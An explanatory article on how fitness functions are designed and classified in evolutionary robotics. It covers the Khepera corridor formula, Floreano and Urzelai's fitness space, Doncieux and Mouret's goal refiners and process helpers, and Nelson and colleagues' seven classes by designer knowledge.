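# Fitness function design in evolutionary robotics: classifications, walking terms and hidden designer knowledge

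## How artificial evolution trains a robot

In evolutionary robotics, researchers breed robot controllers instead of writing them. A controller is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The researcher begins with a population of random controllers, lets each one control a robot for a short while, scores the result, and fills the next population with altered copies of the controllers that scored well. After tens or hundreds of rounds, the robots can often do something recognisable, such as steer around obstacles, walk or head for a light. The rule that produces the score is called the fitness function, and it is the researcher's main way of influencing what the robots end up doing. In a smaller number of studies, researchers also evolve the robots' bodies.

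Floreano and Keller, in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea of evolving robots to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines would be too difficult for a human to design and that mutation and selection might produce them instead. Work on robots began only in the early 1990s. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, name four founding groups: the University of Southern California, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, Sussex University and the Italian National Research Council.

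Designing a robot's control system by hand gets harder as the number of possible interactions between its modules grows, and that number rises much faster than the number of modules. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), of the Sussex group, therefore expected hand design to become "prohibitively difficult" and thought it was already near its limit. They argued that evolution would need no assumptions about how to achieve a behavior, as long as the evaluation function included that behavior "directly or implicitly". But someone still has to write the evaluation function, and they may build into it the assumptions that evolution was supposed to make unnecessary.

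### One generation

In Lausanne, Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved a small wheeled robot to drive around a looped corridor without hitting the walls. They first reported the experiment in 1994 and used it again in 1996 as the benchmark for a harder task.

Each generation starts from a set of genomes, each a string of numbers or bits that describes one controller. In the Lausanne experiment, a genome held 20 numbers, which set the connection strengths and thresholds of a small neural network. The network had a fixed layout, with an input for each of the eight proximity sensors and an output for each of the two wheels. The first 80 genomes were random. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) report in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* that about 40 percent of the research uses neural networks and about 30 percent uses programs that evolution can rewrite. Much of the work on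 legged robots evolves only the timing and joint settings of a walking program that somebody has already written.

A computer then builds the controller from the genome and uses it to drive the robot for one timed run, called a trial. In Lausanne a trial lasted 80 motor actions of about 300 milliseconds each. The computer calculated a score at every action and averaged the scores over the trial. Before testing the next controller, it drove the robot at random wheel speeds for five seconds so that the new controller would not start from the position where the last one had stopped.

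Selection began after all 80 controllers had been tested. Floreano and Mondada rescaled the scores, then gave each controller a chance of offspring in proportion to its score. Ignoring the rescaling, a controller with three times the average score would have an average of three copies in the next generation, and one with a score of zero would have none. The computer then paired the copies at random. Each pair had a 0.1 probability of swapping the tails of their genomes at a random point (recombination, or crossover). Each number also had a 0.2 probability of mutating, which added a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, so an average offspring differed from its parent in about four of its 20 numbers. The 80 new genomes replaced the old ones, and the cycle began again.

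The procedure selects robots only by their scores, so two controllers with equal scores are equally likely to reproduce, even if one moves smoothly and the other lurches. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, note that reproduction without any fitness function amounts to genetic drift, the random change in traits that biologists see in small populations. Likewise, if a single trait has no effect on the score, whether it persists is a matter of chance. If a trait affects the score only through the robot's surroundings, for example because robots with that trait crash more often, then the surroundings determine whether it persists, and the experimenter may find out only afterwards.

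Researchers often picture the possible genomes as points on a map, called a fitness landscape, where the height of the ground at each point is that genome's score. A genome of 20 numbers needs a map with 20 dimensions, which nobody can draw, but the picture still explains some common failures. A population can get stuck on a low hill because every small mutation leads downhill. It can also start on a plain where every controller scores the same, so selection cannot favour any of them (the bootstrap problem). Nelson and colleagues describe the landscapes of evolutionary robotics as extremely rugged and sometimes shifting, and say that the field puts little effort into analysing them. In practice, researchers find out how good a genome is by running it.

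### Robots, simulators and time

The Lausanne robot was a Khepera, a 70-gram disc 55 millimetres across with two motor-driven wheels. Its eight infrared sensors, six on one side and two on the other, detect objects within four or five centimetres. Crashing it costs little, which matters because most early controllers drive into walls. It became the most common robot in the field.

Legged robots are harder to train than wheeled ones. A wheeled robot moves as soon as its motors turn, but most legged robots have between 12 and 20 joints to coordinate, and simply powering them is very unlikely to produce a walk. Early legged robots also needed a person to score them. Silva and colleagues report that when Lewis and colleagues in Southern California evolved controllers for a six-legged robot in 1992, a human observer had to watch and score every trial. Other robots started purely as software. Karl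 Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks that fought over a cube. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved machines made of bars and actuators, selecting them for the distance they covered, then built the best ones with a 3-D printer.

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether to run trials in a simulator or on a physical robot. Harvey and colleagues expected to need simulation for most trials because testing a large population over many generations would take too long on hardware, but they wanted noise at every level of the simulator and regular checks against the real robot. In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) favored physical robots, arguing that a simulator leaves out wear and malfunction and that a realistic one can cost more than a robot.

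Evolving controllers on a real robot is slow. Each trial took 24 seconds plus five seconds of shaking, so testing 80 controllers took the 39 minutes per generation that they report. A hundred generations therefore took about 65 hours of continuous driving by a single Khepera. A predator-and-prey experiment that Floreano and Keller describe had ten runs of 100 generations in simulation but only three runs of 25 generations on real robots. Most of the projects in the survey by Meyer, Husbands and Harvey, *Evolutionary Robotics: a Survey of Applications and Problems*, compromised by evolving controllers in simulation and then loading the winners onto a robot. Some winners then fail because the simulator differs from the world, a difference researchers call the reality gap.

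Populations of around 100 and runs of 100 to 300 generations are common, though some simulated runs last 1,000 generations. A single run is weak evidence, whatever its size, because the procedure is random throughout. Floreano and Mondada averaged their published curves over three runs.

### Scoring a Khepera

What they wanted was a robot that explored while avoiding obstacles. A Khepera cannot measure exploration. It has no way of knowing where it is, and Floreano and Mondada had decided that the score should use only quantities that the robot itself could register. So they built a substitute out of wheel speeds and proximity readings. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, give the score at each time step as

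$$\Phi = V\,(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})\,(1-i)$$

All three variables run from 0 to 1. *V* is a measure of the average rotation speed of the two wheels. Δ*v* is the absolute difference between the signed wheel speeds, with forward positive and backward negative. *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which rises as the robot nears a wall. The first factor therefore rewards speed, the second straightness and the third distance from walls.

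Only Δ*v* uses the signs of the wheel speeds. Floreano's *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics* states that the first factor, *V*, measures wheel speed "without regard to direction of rotation". A robot spinning on the spot, with one wheel at full speed forward and the other at full speed backward, therefore has the highest possible *V*, and only the straightness factor keeps it from a perfect score. If *V* averaged the signed speeds instead, they would cancel and *V* would be zero.

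The table gives the score for four idealised robots, each doing one thing for the whole trial. The last three columns each show the score with one factor deleted.

| Behavior | *V* | Δ*v* | *i* | Full formula | No speed factor | No straightness factor | No wall factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight at full speed in the open | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spinning at full speed in the open | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
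| Standing still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressed against a wall, wheels slipping | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With all three factors in place, only the first robot scores. If any one is missing, some useless behavior scores just as well in theory and better in the corridor. The passages are 8 to 12 centimetres wide, so a robot driving straight soon nears a wall. Then *i* rises, the robot has to turn, and its score drops. Under the incomplete formula, a robot that spins in a clear spot or sits still can keep a perfect score for the whole trial.

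A real robot's wheels may stall when they push against a wall, which lowers the speed factor *V* as well. Floreano mentions robots that backed into obstacles their rear sensors missed, and the speed factor ruined their scores. He expects that without the wall factor, robots would drive straight at full speed until they crashed.

These are deductions from the formula, and Floreano presents them that way. Floreano and Mondada later ran an experiment without the straightness factor, and noted that a robot could now score reasonably well by spinning far from the walls. The robots that evolved still drove in nearly straight lines, but that arena also contained a battery charger, and a robot stopped gaining fitness when its battery ran out.

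Floreano and Mondada multiplied the three factors, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. If they had averaged the factors, each of the three useless robots would have scored two thirds. The square root increases the penalty for turning. For example, a robot in the open that curves gently, with one wheel at full speed and the other at 80 percent, has a *V* of 0.9 and a Δ*v* of 0.1, on a scale where full speed in opposite directions counts as 1. The root lowers its score from 0.81 to about 0.62.

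In the first generations, most of the real robots rotated in place, while the best crept straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second. The Khepera's top speed is 80 millimetres per second, so even the best scored at most about 0.025. By around the 50th generation, the best robots made smooth laps of the corridor without touching the walls. Their scores were still low compared with those in the table (the scale of the published graph ends at 0.3), partly because some sensor was nearly always active in such narrow passages.

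The fitness formula does not specify several of the robots' habits. Although it rewards speed without limit, the best robots settled at 48 millimetres per second and went no faster even when Floreano and Mondada extended evolution to generation 200. The researchers attributed this to the sensors, which updated only every 300 milliseconds. At top speed a Khepera covers 24 millimetres between readings, and it detects a wall only from four or five centimetres away. Floreano and Keller report that robots forced to drive faster in additional experiments had high collision rates, which supports this explanation.

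The direction of travel is a similar case. The formula gives forward and backward driving the same score, and the body is round, yet in every run the robots evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front. Robots that drove the other way got stuck in corners of the corridor that they could not detect, and their lines soon died out. The preferred turning direction varied between runs, depending on the random starting conditions.

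Floreano and Mondada gave two different accounts of how much of the finished behavior the designers had supplied. In 1994 they called the experimenter's role "rather small", limited to the survival criterion and the overall structure of the network. Two years later they described the same formula as "very precisely engineered", and said that the behavior of evolved agents of this kind "is dictated by the experimenter". The second account seems more accurate, at least for the driving itself. A formula built from speed, straightness and distance from walls already describes most of what a good lap of a corridor looks like. Evolution added a network that could drive this way with those sensors and at that refresh rate, without the designers specifying how.

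## Classifying fitness functions by what they measure and what each term is for

In the 1990s, researchers mostly found their fitness functions by trial and error. As Floreano and Urzelai describe it, a researcher writes a function from experience, tries it out, and then keeps changing it to add constraints. They knew of no way to derive the function from a description of the desired behavior. In 2000 they proposed a way to describe and compare existing functions, which they called fitness space (not to be confused with the fitness landscape). It has three axes, and a function's position on each depends on the quantities the designer included.

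### The three axes

One axis runs from functional to behavioral. A functional term measures the inner workings that cause a behavior, and a behavioral term measures the effects. For a walking robot, a functional score might measure the frequency and amplitude of the controller's oscillations, as Lewis and colleagues did in the early stages of evolving their six-legged robot. A behavioral score might measure the distance the robot covers in a fixed time. (Nelson and colleagues later gave the word "behavioral" almost the opposite meaning.)

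To write a functional score, the designer has to know which oscillations will make that particular body walk. If the designer is right, the evolved gait will closely match the intended one. But the score doesn't measure what happens outside the controller. Floreano and Urzelai give the example of a wheel that gradually wears down, so that the robot begins to veer to one side. The activity inside the controller doesn't change, so a purely functional score doesn't change either, and selection does nothing to correct the drift. A behavioral score based on where the robot went would fall, and controllers that compensated for the worn wheel would leave more offspring. However, behavioral scores accept any method that works, so a designer who rewards distance in the hope of evolving walking may get crawling instead.

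The line between cause and effect is less clear than this example suggests. Floreano and Urzelai count the state of the motors as behavioral, so by their rule the Lausanne formula, which uses wheel speeds and proximity readings, is behavioral too. Yet wheel speed is only a cause of where the robot goes. If one wheel had worn down to a smaller diameter, two wheels turning at equal speed would carry the robot along a curve, and the straightness factor would still be perfect. The score would drop only when the robot came close to a wall.

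Another axis, from external to internal, depends on whether the robot can take the measurement itself. Its energy level and sensor readings are internal. The exact distance between a robot and an obstacle is external, because the robot cannot estimate it reliably from wheel counts or infrared sensors. The difference has little practical effect in a simulator, where the programmer can look up every position. On a physical robot, an external function can require an overhead camera and tracking software. Floreano and Urzelai therefore advise against external functions when evolution will start in simulation and continue on a physical robot.

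They also argue that an outside observer's idea of good behavior may not suit the robot. Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, support this with a predator-prey experiment. Their score used time, which a robot's own clock can measure. The prey scored more the longer it avoided contact, and the predator scored more the sooner it made contact. Cliff and Miller's earlier simulations had used the distance between the two robots instead. Floreano and Urzelai evolved robots in simulation with the time-based score, then calculated how the best of each generation would have scored on distance. Almost all the best prey did equally well on both measures, but the best predators did very badly on distance. The prey was faster, so a predator that always chased it would usually fail. The successful predators waited beside a wall, or attacked only when the prey was moving in a certain direction,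 so they spent most of the trial far from the prey and would have lost points under a distance-based score.

This example shows the risk of relying on an observer's assumptions, but it is weaker evidence for internal measurement, because an overhead camera could time the first contact just as well as an onboard clock. The time-based score left predators free to ambush because it measured the catch itself, whereas the closeness score relied on a guess about how to catch prey. Floreano and Urzelai themselves note that internal functions do not always constrain evolution less.

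The remaining axis, from explicit to implicit, concerns how many constraints the designer imposes, which can be roughly estimated by counting the terms in the function. The implicit end includes simulated ecosystems in which an organism reproduces whenever its energy reaches a threshold. A more explicit version would separately reward the organism for gathering food, keeping away from predators and recognising its own species. Each added term gives the designer more control over the result, but also another weight to choose. More terms can also create local optima in the fitness landscape or cause the bootstrap problem. Floreano and Urzelai add that robots evolved under many explicit terms can hardly do anything unexpected, because an observer has largely decided their abilities beforehand.

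Floreano and Urzelai place conventional optimization in the corner of the space for functional, external and explicit fitness functions. They place their own goal, the self-organization of autonomous robots, in the opposite corner, for behavioral, internal and implicit functions. An engineer who needs one particular gait might reasonably choose a different part of the space.

### Two imaginary walking functions

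Floreano and Urzelai illustrate the axes with two invented fitness functions for a legged robot:

$$f_1 = 2a + b\,d \qquad\qquad f_2 = c + d$$

The variables are:

- *a*, the oscillation frequency of the leg controller, which earns more the better it matches a frequency chosen by the designer (functional, internal)
- *b*, the distance the robot covers (behavioral, external)
- *c*, the state of the motors, which is highest when they receive the most current (behavioral, internal)
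- *d*, the state of a bump sensor under the belly, which is highest when the belly is off the floor (behavioral, internal)

The function *f*₁ is more functional than *f*₂ because of *a*, and more external because of *b*. It is also more explicit, because it has three measured quantities instead of two and an extra weight on the leg rhythm. Floreano and Urzelai expect it to produce efficient gaits of a specific kind, if the designer has chosen the rhythm well. They also expect it to need more generations, a larger population and equipment to measure distance. The function *f*₂ needs no equipment beyond the robot, and a researcher could use it without knowing how the robot's legs work.

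To see which robots each function favors, suppose every variable runs from 0 to 1, and *a* is 1 when the leg rhythm is exactly what the designer prescribed and 0 when it is far off.

| Robot | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *f*₁ | *f*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks far with the prescribed rhythm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** | **2** |
| Walks equally far with another rhythm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | **2** |
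| Dances on the spot with the prescribed rhythm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** | **2** |
| Dances on the spot with another rhythm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **2** |
| Drags its belly equally far with another rhythm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | **1** |

Under *f*₂, both walkers and both dancers get the maximum score. The function rewards active motors and a raised belly, and a robot can have both without going anywhere. Selection therefore doesn't favor walkers over dancers, and since waving the legs takes less coordination than walking, dancers will probably evolve first. Floreano and Urzelai likewise predict that *f*₂ "may well generate robots that dance without covering much forward distance".

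The table also shows a weakness in *f*₁. A robot that moves on the spot in the prescribed rhythm scores 2, while a robot that walks the full distance in another rhythm scores 1. Because *f*₁ weights *a* so heavily, a robot gains more from matching the designer's theory of walking than from walking. Both functions are thought experiments, so nobody knows how often evolution would produce a robot that moves on the spot.

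*f*₁ and *f*₂ are easy to compare because *f*₁ is further from self-organization on all three axes. If one function were more internal than another but also more explicit, the axes alone would not settle which was closer to self-organization. Fitness space also ranks functions without measuring the distance between them, so it can't show that *f*₁ is twice as explicit as *f*₂. Floreano and Urzelai compare it to scratching one mineral with another, which shows which is softer but not by how much. They also say that the space is not a recipe for writing a fitness function for a given problem.

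### Paying only for the end of a sequence

Their own example of a behavioral, internal and implicit function comes from an experiment with a Khepera robot in a rectangular arena. A lamp hung at one end above a gray patch of floor. It was off at the start of each trial, and the robot could turn it on only by driving over a black patch at the other end. A trial lasted 500 cycles of 100 milliseconds, or 50 seconds. The robot's fitness was the fraction of those cycles that it spent on the gray patch while the lamp was on.

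To score well, a robot had to find the switch, drive over it, cross to the lamp and stay there. The function rewards only the last step. A robot scores zero if it waits under the dark lamp for the whole trial, or if it switches the lamp on and then stays away from it. No robot can reach a fitness of 1, because the trip takes time. Floreano and Urzelai deliberately left out rewards for avoiding walls, driving straight, recognising the switch or following light, but they painted a black stripe on the wall above the switch, where the robot's camera could see it.

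They count the function as internal because the robot carried the light sensors that supplied the score. One of these, underneath the robot, read the color of the floor. Its readings went to the computer that ran the lamp and kept the score, but not to the controller. An internal score can therefore use information that the controller lacks. In a follow-up test on a Koala, a larger, six-wheeled robot, a laser positioning system supplied the robot's location for the score. The rule was nearly the same, but it now depended on an external device.

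Floreano and Urzelai ran the Khepera experiment with several genetic encodings, ten times each. In the conventional encoding, the genome set a fixed strength for every connection in the neural network, and the best robots reached a fitness of about 0.5. They drove in loops around the arena, somewhat attracted to the stripe and the lamp, and crossed both patches often enough to score. In another encoding, the genome held rules for changing the connections during the trial. The best of these robots reached about 0.6, or 30 of the 50 seconds under the lit lamp, and they matched the conventional robots' best score in fewer than half as many generations. They drove fairly straight to the switch and then changed course for the lamp. They did much worse when the researchers disabled the camera, so they had not been finding the switch by random search.

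A score that rewards only the end of a sequence risks the bootstrap problem. One of the encodings gave every connection into a given neuron the same fixed strength. Its robots scored zero throughout, so evolution never got started.

That failure also supports a limit that Floreano and Urzelai put on their own scheme, which is that comparisons in fitness space hold only if the sensors, surroundings, task, controller design, genetic encoding and everything else stay constant. Here the fitness function, robot and arena were the same, and changing only the encoding took the best robots from 0 to 0.6, a difference that could not have been predicted by comparing fitness functions alone.

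### What each term is for

Fitness space classifies a term by what it measures, which gives little indication of why the designer included it. For example, the formula for *f*₁ would be the same whether the designer included the leg rhythm *a* to get a robot that moves in a certain style or because random controllers never take a first step without some added reward.

*Beyond Black-Box Optimization* (Doncieux and Mouret, 2014) instead sorted the field's methods by purpose. A fitness function both defines the goal and guides the search (Doncieux, 2014, *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics*). In Doncieux and Mouret's scheme, a goal refiner adds a requirement and so changes which solution is best, while a process helper makes the search more efficient without changing the best solution. Either kind is task-specific if it contains knowledge about how to solve the task, and task-agnostic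 if it does not. The scheme covers anything that influences selection, including separate scores that a researcher uses alongside the main one.

A reward for behaving differently from the rest of the population is a task-agnostic process helper. Doncieux used one with a simulated robot whose main score was the number of balls it collected. Populations often converge too early on one mediocre behavior. Keeping a variety of neural networks does not prevent this, because many different networks produce the same behavior, so the extra score compares behaviors directly. The designer still has to decide how to describe a behavior. Doncieux lists general descriptions, such as the path the robot took, and descriptions devised for a particular experiment, such as the state of the robot's surroundings. The second kind can reintroduce some knowledge of the task.

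Transferability, a score for how well a simulated behavior is likely to carry over to the physical robot, is a task-agnostic goal refiner. *Evolutionary Robotics: What, Why, and Where to* (Doncieux, Bredeche, Mouret and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers test about a dozen controllers on the real robot during evolution and use the results to predict how the others would do. The method needs no knowledge of how to walk or collect balls, but it changes which controller is best, because the gait that scores highest in the simulator no longer wins if it is likely to fail on the robot.

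Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015) give a well-tested example of a task-specific process helper in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*. They simulated six robots in a circular arena with 18 lit beacons. A beacon went out only when enough robots were within 25 centimetres of it at once, and the main score was the fraction of beacons put out. When a beacon needed two robots, some runs scored zero for many generations until a team succeeded by chance, and when it needed three, most runs never began to improve.

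Trianni and López-Ibáñez then added a second score, the average fraction of beacons that each robot visited. This score is a hint about how to do the task, since a robot that stops forever at the first beacon it finds will probably wait there alone. They kept the two scores separate and used multi-objective selection to look for a range of controllers that balance them differently. Afterwards they judged the controllers by the main score. With the added score, every run of the three-robot version produced a satisfactory team. In the two-robot version, where evolution could usually start without it, the added score made no substantial difference to the best teams.

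### When a helper changes the goal

A term added as a process helper can become a goal refiner if it stays in the score. In *f*₁, for example, suppose the designer wants distance with the belly off the floor, which *b·d* measures, and adds 2*a* only to get the legs moving. Suppose also that the prescribed leg rhythm can carry the robot at most 0.6 of the greatest possible distance, while a rhythm that nobody thought of can carry it the full 1.0. On *b·d* alone, the unexpected rhythm scores 1.0 and the prescribed one 0.6. Keeping 2*a* in the sum raises the prescribed rhythm's score to 2.6 and leaves the other at 1.0, so evolution favors a slower robot. Removing *a* once the legs are moving restores the original ranking.

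The beacon task could go wrong in the same way. A robot that hurries from beacon to beacon visits many of them, but it has to wait at each one if its teammates are to join it. If the three-robot version added the two scores together, a team whose members each rushed past all 18 beacons, without three of them ever meeting, would get 1 for visits and 0 for beacons put out, a total of 1. A team that waited and put out half the beacons might get 0.5 for those and as little as 0.25 for visits, a total of 0.75, so it would have fewer offspring than the team that put out none. Trianni and López-Ibáñez did not run this version, but they give the conflict between visiting and waiting as a reason to keep the scores apart.

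They did test weighted sums in a flocking task, where ten simulated robots had to travel as far as possible while staying together. With equal weights, evolution tended to produce tightly packed groups that went nowhere, and such groups still appeared when travel had 80 percent of the weight. A group that stayed together and travelled far would have scored higher than a motionless one under any of those weights, so the failure did not come from a changed goal. Instead, the populations easily found groups that stayed together by standing still, and then had trouble evolving away from them.

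Doncieux's definitions classify a method by what it is intended to do, but some helpers also change the goal unintentionally. For example, many researchers make simulation usable by adding noise, so that evolution cannot exploit the simulator's inaccuracies. Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues point out that the noise also penalises any controller that performs better but is slightly less robust. They write that such methods "critically, and often covertly" influence evolution, and typically act as goal refiners.

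Trianni and López-Ibáñez admit that it is sometimes unclear whether a designer intends a term as a real requirement or only as a stand-in for one. The Lausanne formula, which stood in for a measure of exploration, has this ambiguity. They tried the formula, without its square root, on a different simulated robot in a looping maze. The best robots drove fast, spun away from each wall, and always turned in the same direction. These robots scored high but got trapped in parts of the maze and visited less than 20 percent of it. In the original experiment, with another robot, network and corridor, much the same formula had produced smooth laps.

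Trianni and López-Ibáñez then split the formula into two scores, one for moving fast and straight and one for keeping away from walls, and again used multi-objective selection. Some of the resulting controllers were useless, including some that drove fast but could not avoid anything. Others followed a wall at a steady distance and explored the maze well, though more slowly than the robots from the single formula. To identify these, the researchers measured how much of the maze each robot had visited, which neither score included. This moved part of the designer's judgement from the formula to the choice among finished controllers.

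## Classifying fitness functions by how much of the solution they contain

Nelson and colleagues ranked whole fitness functions by how much the designer already knew about the solution, which they call a priori knowledge. Their survey concentrates on projects that involved real robots. Fitness space counts a function's constraints instead, and Doncieux and Mouret's scheme separates terms that contain knowledge of the task from terms that don't.

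The classification was developed with autonomous robots in mind, which have to manage without their designers. An engineer can usually describe a factory robot's job with a mathematical model and then optimise a well-defined procedure. The designer of an autonomous robot knows what the robot should do, but often not how, and the robot may meet situations nobody foresaw. If evolution works only when the designer can already specify the solution, it is little help in those situations.

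For the same reason, Nelson and colleagues don't count faster evolution as much of an advance. They give the example of light-seeking, a standard task in the field. Halving the computing time needed to evolve it would not impress them, but evolving a similar skill with much less help from the designer would, because the robots would have learned a larger share of the control themselves. By this standard, the best work evolves the most complex tasks with the least knowledge in the fitness function. That suits the field's long-term ambition, but an engineer who needs a working robot soon has no reason to leave useful knowledge out of the fitness function.

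Nelson had already argued in *Competitive relative performance and fitness selection for evolutionary robotics* (2003) that the choice of fitness function was the main thing holding the field back. The project described there evolved teams of robots to play Capture the Flag in mazes, using neural networks that took 150 or more inputs from processed video. Its fitness function was meant to get evolution started and then to limit human bias in later generations.

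### Seven classes

The ranking is based on the difference between outcome terms and method terms. An outcome term measures what the robot achieved, such as reaching a light, while a method term measures how it acts, such as turning when a front sensor detects a wall. Nelson and colleagues call outcome terms "aggregate" and method terms "behavioral", and use the same words for functions that contain only one kind.

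The table lists their seven classes, from the most knowledge to the least. The last column counts the projects in the survey's summary tables.

| Class | A priori knowledge | What earns fitness | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Matching a set of correct responses | None listed |
| Behavioral | High | Acting in the ways the designer prescribes | 10 |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | A simple skill first, then harder ones | 5 |
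| Tailored | Moderate | Full or partial success, often with method terms added | 24 |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | The same thing throughout, in harder and harder surroundings | 2 |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Doing well against other evolving robots | 2 |
| Aggregate | Very low | Completing the task by any means | 10 |

**Training data.** A person might steer a robot by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and the motor commands. A controller then scores well if it produces the same commands from the same readings. Nelson and colleagues include this class mainly for completeness. They argue that anyone with enough knowledge to assemble a full set of correct responses could use it to write a conventional controller. (This is less obvious when the examples come from a human driver, since people can often steer well without being able to state the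 rules they follow.)

In 1998, Nick Jakobi used a **behavioral** fitness function to evolve an eight-legged robot that walked around without getting stuck on obstacles. The score depended on the speeds of the robot's left and right sides, $v_l$ and $v_r$, and on what its sensors detected. In the open, the robot earned $v_l + v_r$, which rewards walking forward. After its front bumper touched something, it earned $-v_l - v_r$, which rewards backing up. When there was an obstacle on one side, it earned the difference between the two speeds, which rewards turning. No term measured whether the robot got anywhere. Nelson and colleagues describe the system as "programmed in a roundabout way" to reproduce a solution that the designer already knew. Despite this guidance, evolution took 3,500 generations, 10 to 100 times as many as most similar experiments, though few of those involved eight legs.

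With a **functional incremental** fitness function, the designer chooses both the skills the robot learns and the order in which it learns them. Filliat and colleagues (1999), for example, rewarded a simulated six-legged robot first for covering distance and moving its legs, and then for how far it walked before hitting an obstacle.

**Tailored.** Keymeulen and colleagues (1998) evolved a small robot with two cameras to find a target among walls. They tested each controller from 64 starting positions and added up the results:

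$$F = \sum_{64\ \text{trials}} \left[ B + c_1\left(1 - \frac{d}{d_{max}}\right) + c_2\left(1 - \frac{t}{t_{max}}\right) \right]$$

*B* is 1 if the robot found the target and 0 if it didn't, *d* is the remaining distance to the target, and *t* is the time the robot took. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the weights of the last two terms. The distance term eases the bootstrap problem by giving different scores to robots that nearly reach the target and robots that end far from it. After 650 generations with a population of 20, the best controllers could reach the target from all 64 positions.

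**Environmental incremental.** Nakamura (2000) evolved a simulated robot to carry a peg out of an arena and scored it only on how quickly it finished. At first, the robot started with the peg in its gripper. In later stages it had to pick the peg up, and after that it had to find the peg first.

Nelson and Grant (2006) used a competitive fitness function for teams of robots that searched a maze for each other's home marker. They scored each controller as 1.5 × wins − 0.5 × draws − losses. This score doesn't specify how to search, and the task gets harder as the opponents improve. But they used it only if at least one controller in the population could win a game. Otherwise they used a tailored function that rewarded travelling far from the start and penalised getting stuck. Mixed cases like this are one reason competitive functions vary so widely in how much designer knowledge they contain.

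Hornby and colleagues (2000) used an **aggregate** fitness function to evolve ball-pushing in a Sony AIBO, a four-legged robot dog. Fitness was the distance between the ball's first and last positions, averaged over several trials. It didn't depend on whether the robot used its legs, chest or head.

### What the survey found

Behavioral and tailored functions account for 34 of the 53 projects in the table. Designers wrote them by trial and error and, in much of the research, selected for solutions they had imagined before evolution began. Little had changed by 2015, when Trianni and López-Ibáñez wrote that the field still lacked a suitable engineering methodology and that most studies relied heavily on the designer's expertise and intuition.

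The dates show a shift towards functions that contain less knowledge of the solution. All ten behavioral projects date from 1996 to 2001, and all ten aggregate projects from 2000 to 2004. Tailored functions appear throughout.

Most of the tasks were simple. Robots learned to move, to move without hitting things, to reach a place, or to reach a place without hitting things. The most complex evolved behaviors joined three or four skills. Nelson and colleagues name four projects at this level:

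- Stefano Nolfi (1997) evolved a Khepera with a gripper to find pegs, pick them up, carry them to the edge of an arena and drop them outside.
- Floreano and Urzelai (2000) evolved the robot that switched on a lamp and then drove to it.
- Capi and Doya (2005) evolved a robot to visit three places in a fixed order.
- Nelson and Grant (2006) evolved the teams that searched for each other's markers.

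Of these, only Nolfi's project relied on a detailed description of the solution. Nolfi divided the task into parts, evolved most of them separately and wrote one by hand. The scoring procedure allowed only one overall strategy, which was to wander until a peg came into range, grip it, go to the edge and let go. Ten runs of 1,000 generations produced controllers that completed the task in over 90 percent of attempts, both in simulation and on the real robot.

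The other three projects used much less knowledge. Capi and Doya gave a robot one point for reaching the next place in the sequence and took one away for reaching the wrong place. Their only rule about how the robot should do the task was a 30-point penalty for doing nothing but spin. Successful controllers evolved in 50 generations with populations of around 200.

Nakamura's peg-carrying robot is an even closer comparison, because its task was almost identical to Nolfi's. Nakamura replaced Nolfi's elaborate scoring with a single measure of time, and after 600 generations still evolved controllers that could do the whole task. Nelson and colleagues argue from such cases that many of the arguments for complex fitness functions are unsound, at least for simple tasks. For each of the field's common tasks, they also cite successful fitness functions that contain little knowledge of the solution.

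However, the comparison is limited because Nakamura's robot ran only in simulation and Nakamura had to know which parts of the task to teach first. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that designers also supply knowledge when they choose sensors, motors, training environments and starting conditions, but their ranking covers only the fitness function. A function can therefore rank lower because the designer has moved some knowledge into these other choices.

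The survey is also limited to published work, nearly all of which reports success. Nelson and colleagues note that most failed attempts probably never appeared in print. The survey can therefore show that a kind of function has worked, but not how often it fails. The missing failures probably matter most for aggregate functions, because a population in which every robot scores zero leaves a researcher with little to publish. One aggregate project in the survey partly failed. Augustsson and colleagues (2002) scored a winged robot by the height it reached, using a population of only four. The robot learned to generate lift, but never enough to leave the ground.

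Despite the bootstrap problem, Nelson and colleagues think that complex behavior will need some form of aggregate selection. Otherwise, they argue, evolution mostly optimizes strategies that people have designed. They suggest using a tailored function until the robots sometimes succeed, then scoring only success or failure while the robots compete with one another. Nelson and Grant had used essentially this method, and their best controllers could compete with hand-designed ones. That result is encouraging, but it comes from only one game. The survey gives "probably no" as its short answer to whether evolution can produce controllers for arbitrarily difficult tasks.

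### Two meanings of "behavioral"

Nelson and colleagues use "behavioral" for a score that measures how a robot acts, not what it achieves. Floreano and Urzelai had used the word differently eight years earlier, for a score that measures the effects of a behavior rather than its causes.

| What earns fitness | In Floreano and Urzelai's sense | In Nelson and colleagues' sense |
|---|---|---|
| The leg controller oscillates at a prescribed frequency | Functional | Behavioral |
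| The wheels turn fast | Behavioral | Behavioral |
| The robot covers a long distance | Behavioral | Aggregate |
| The robot spends time under a lamp that it has switched on | Behavioral | Tailored |

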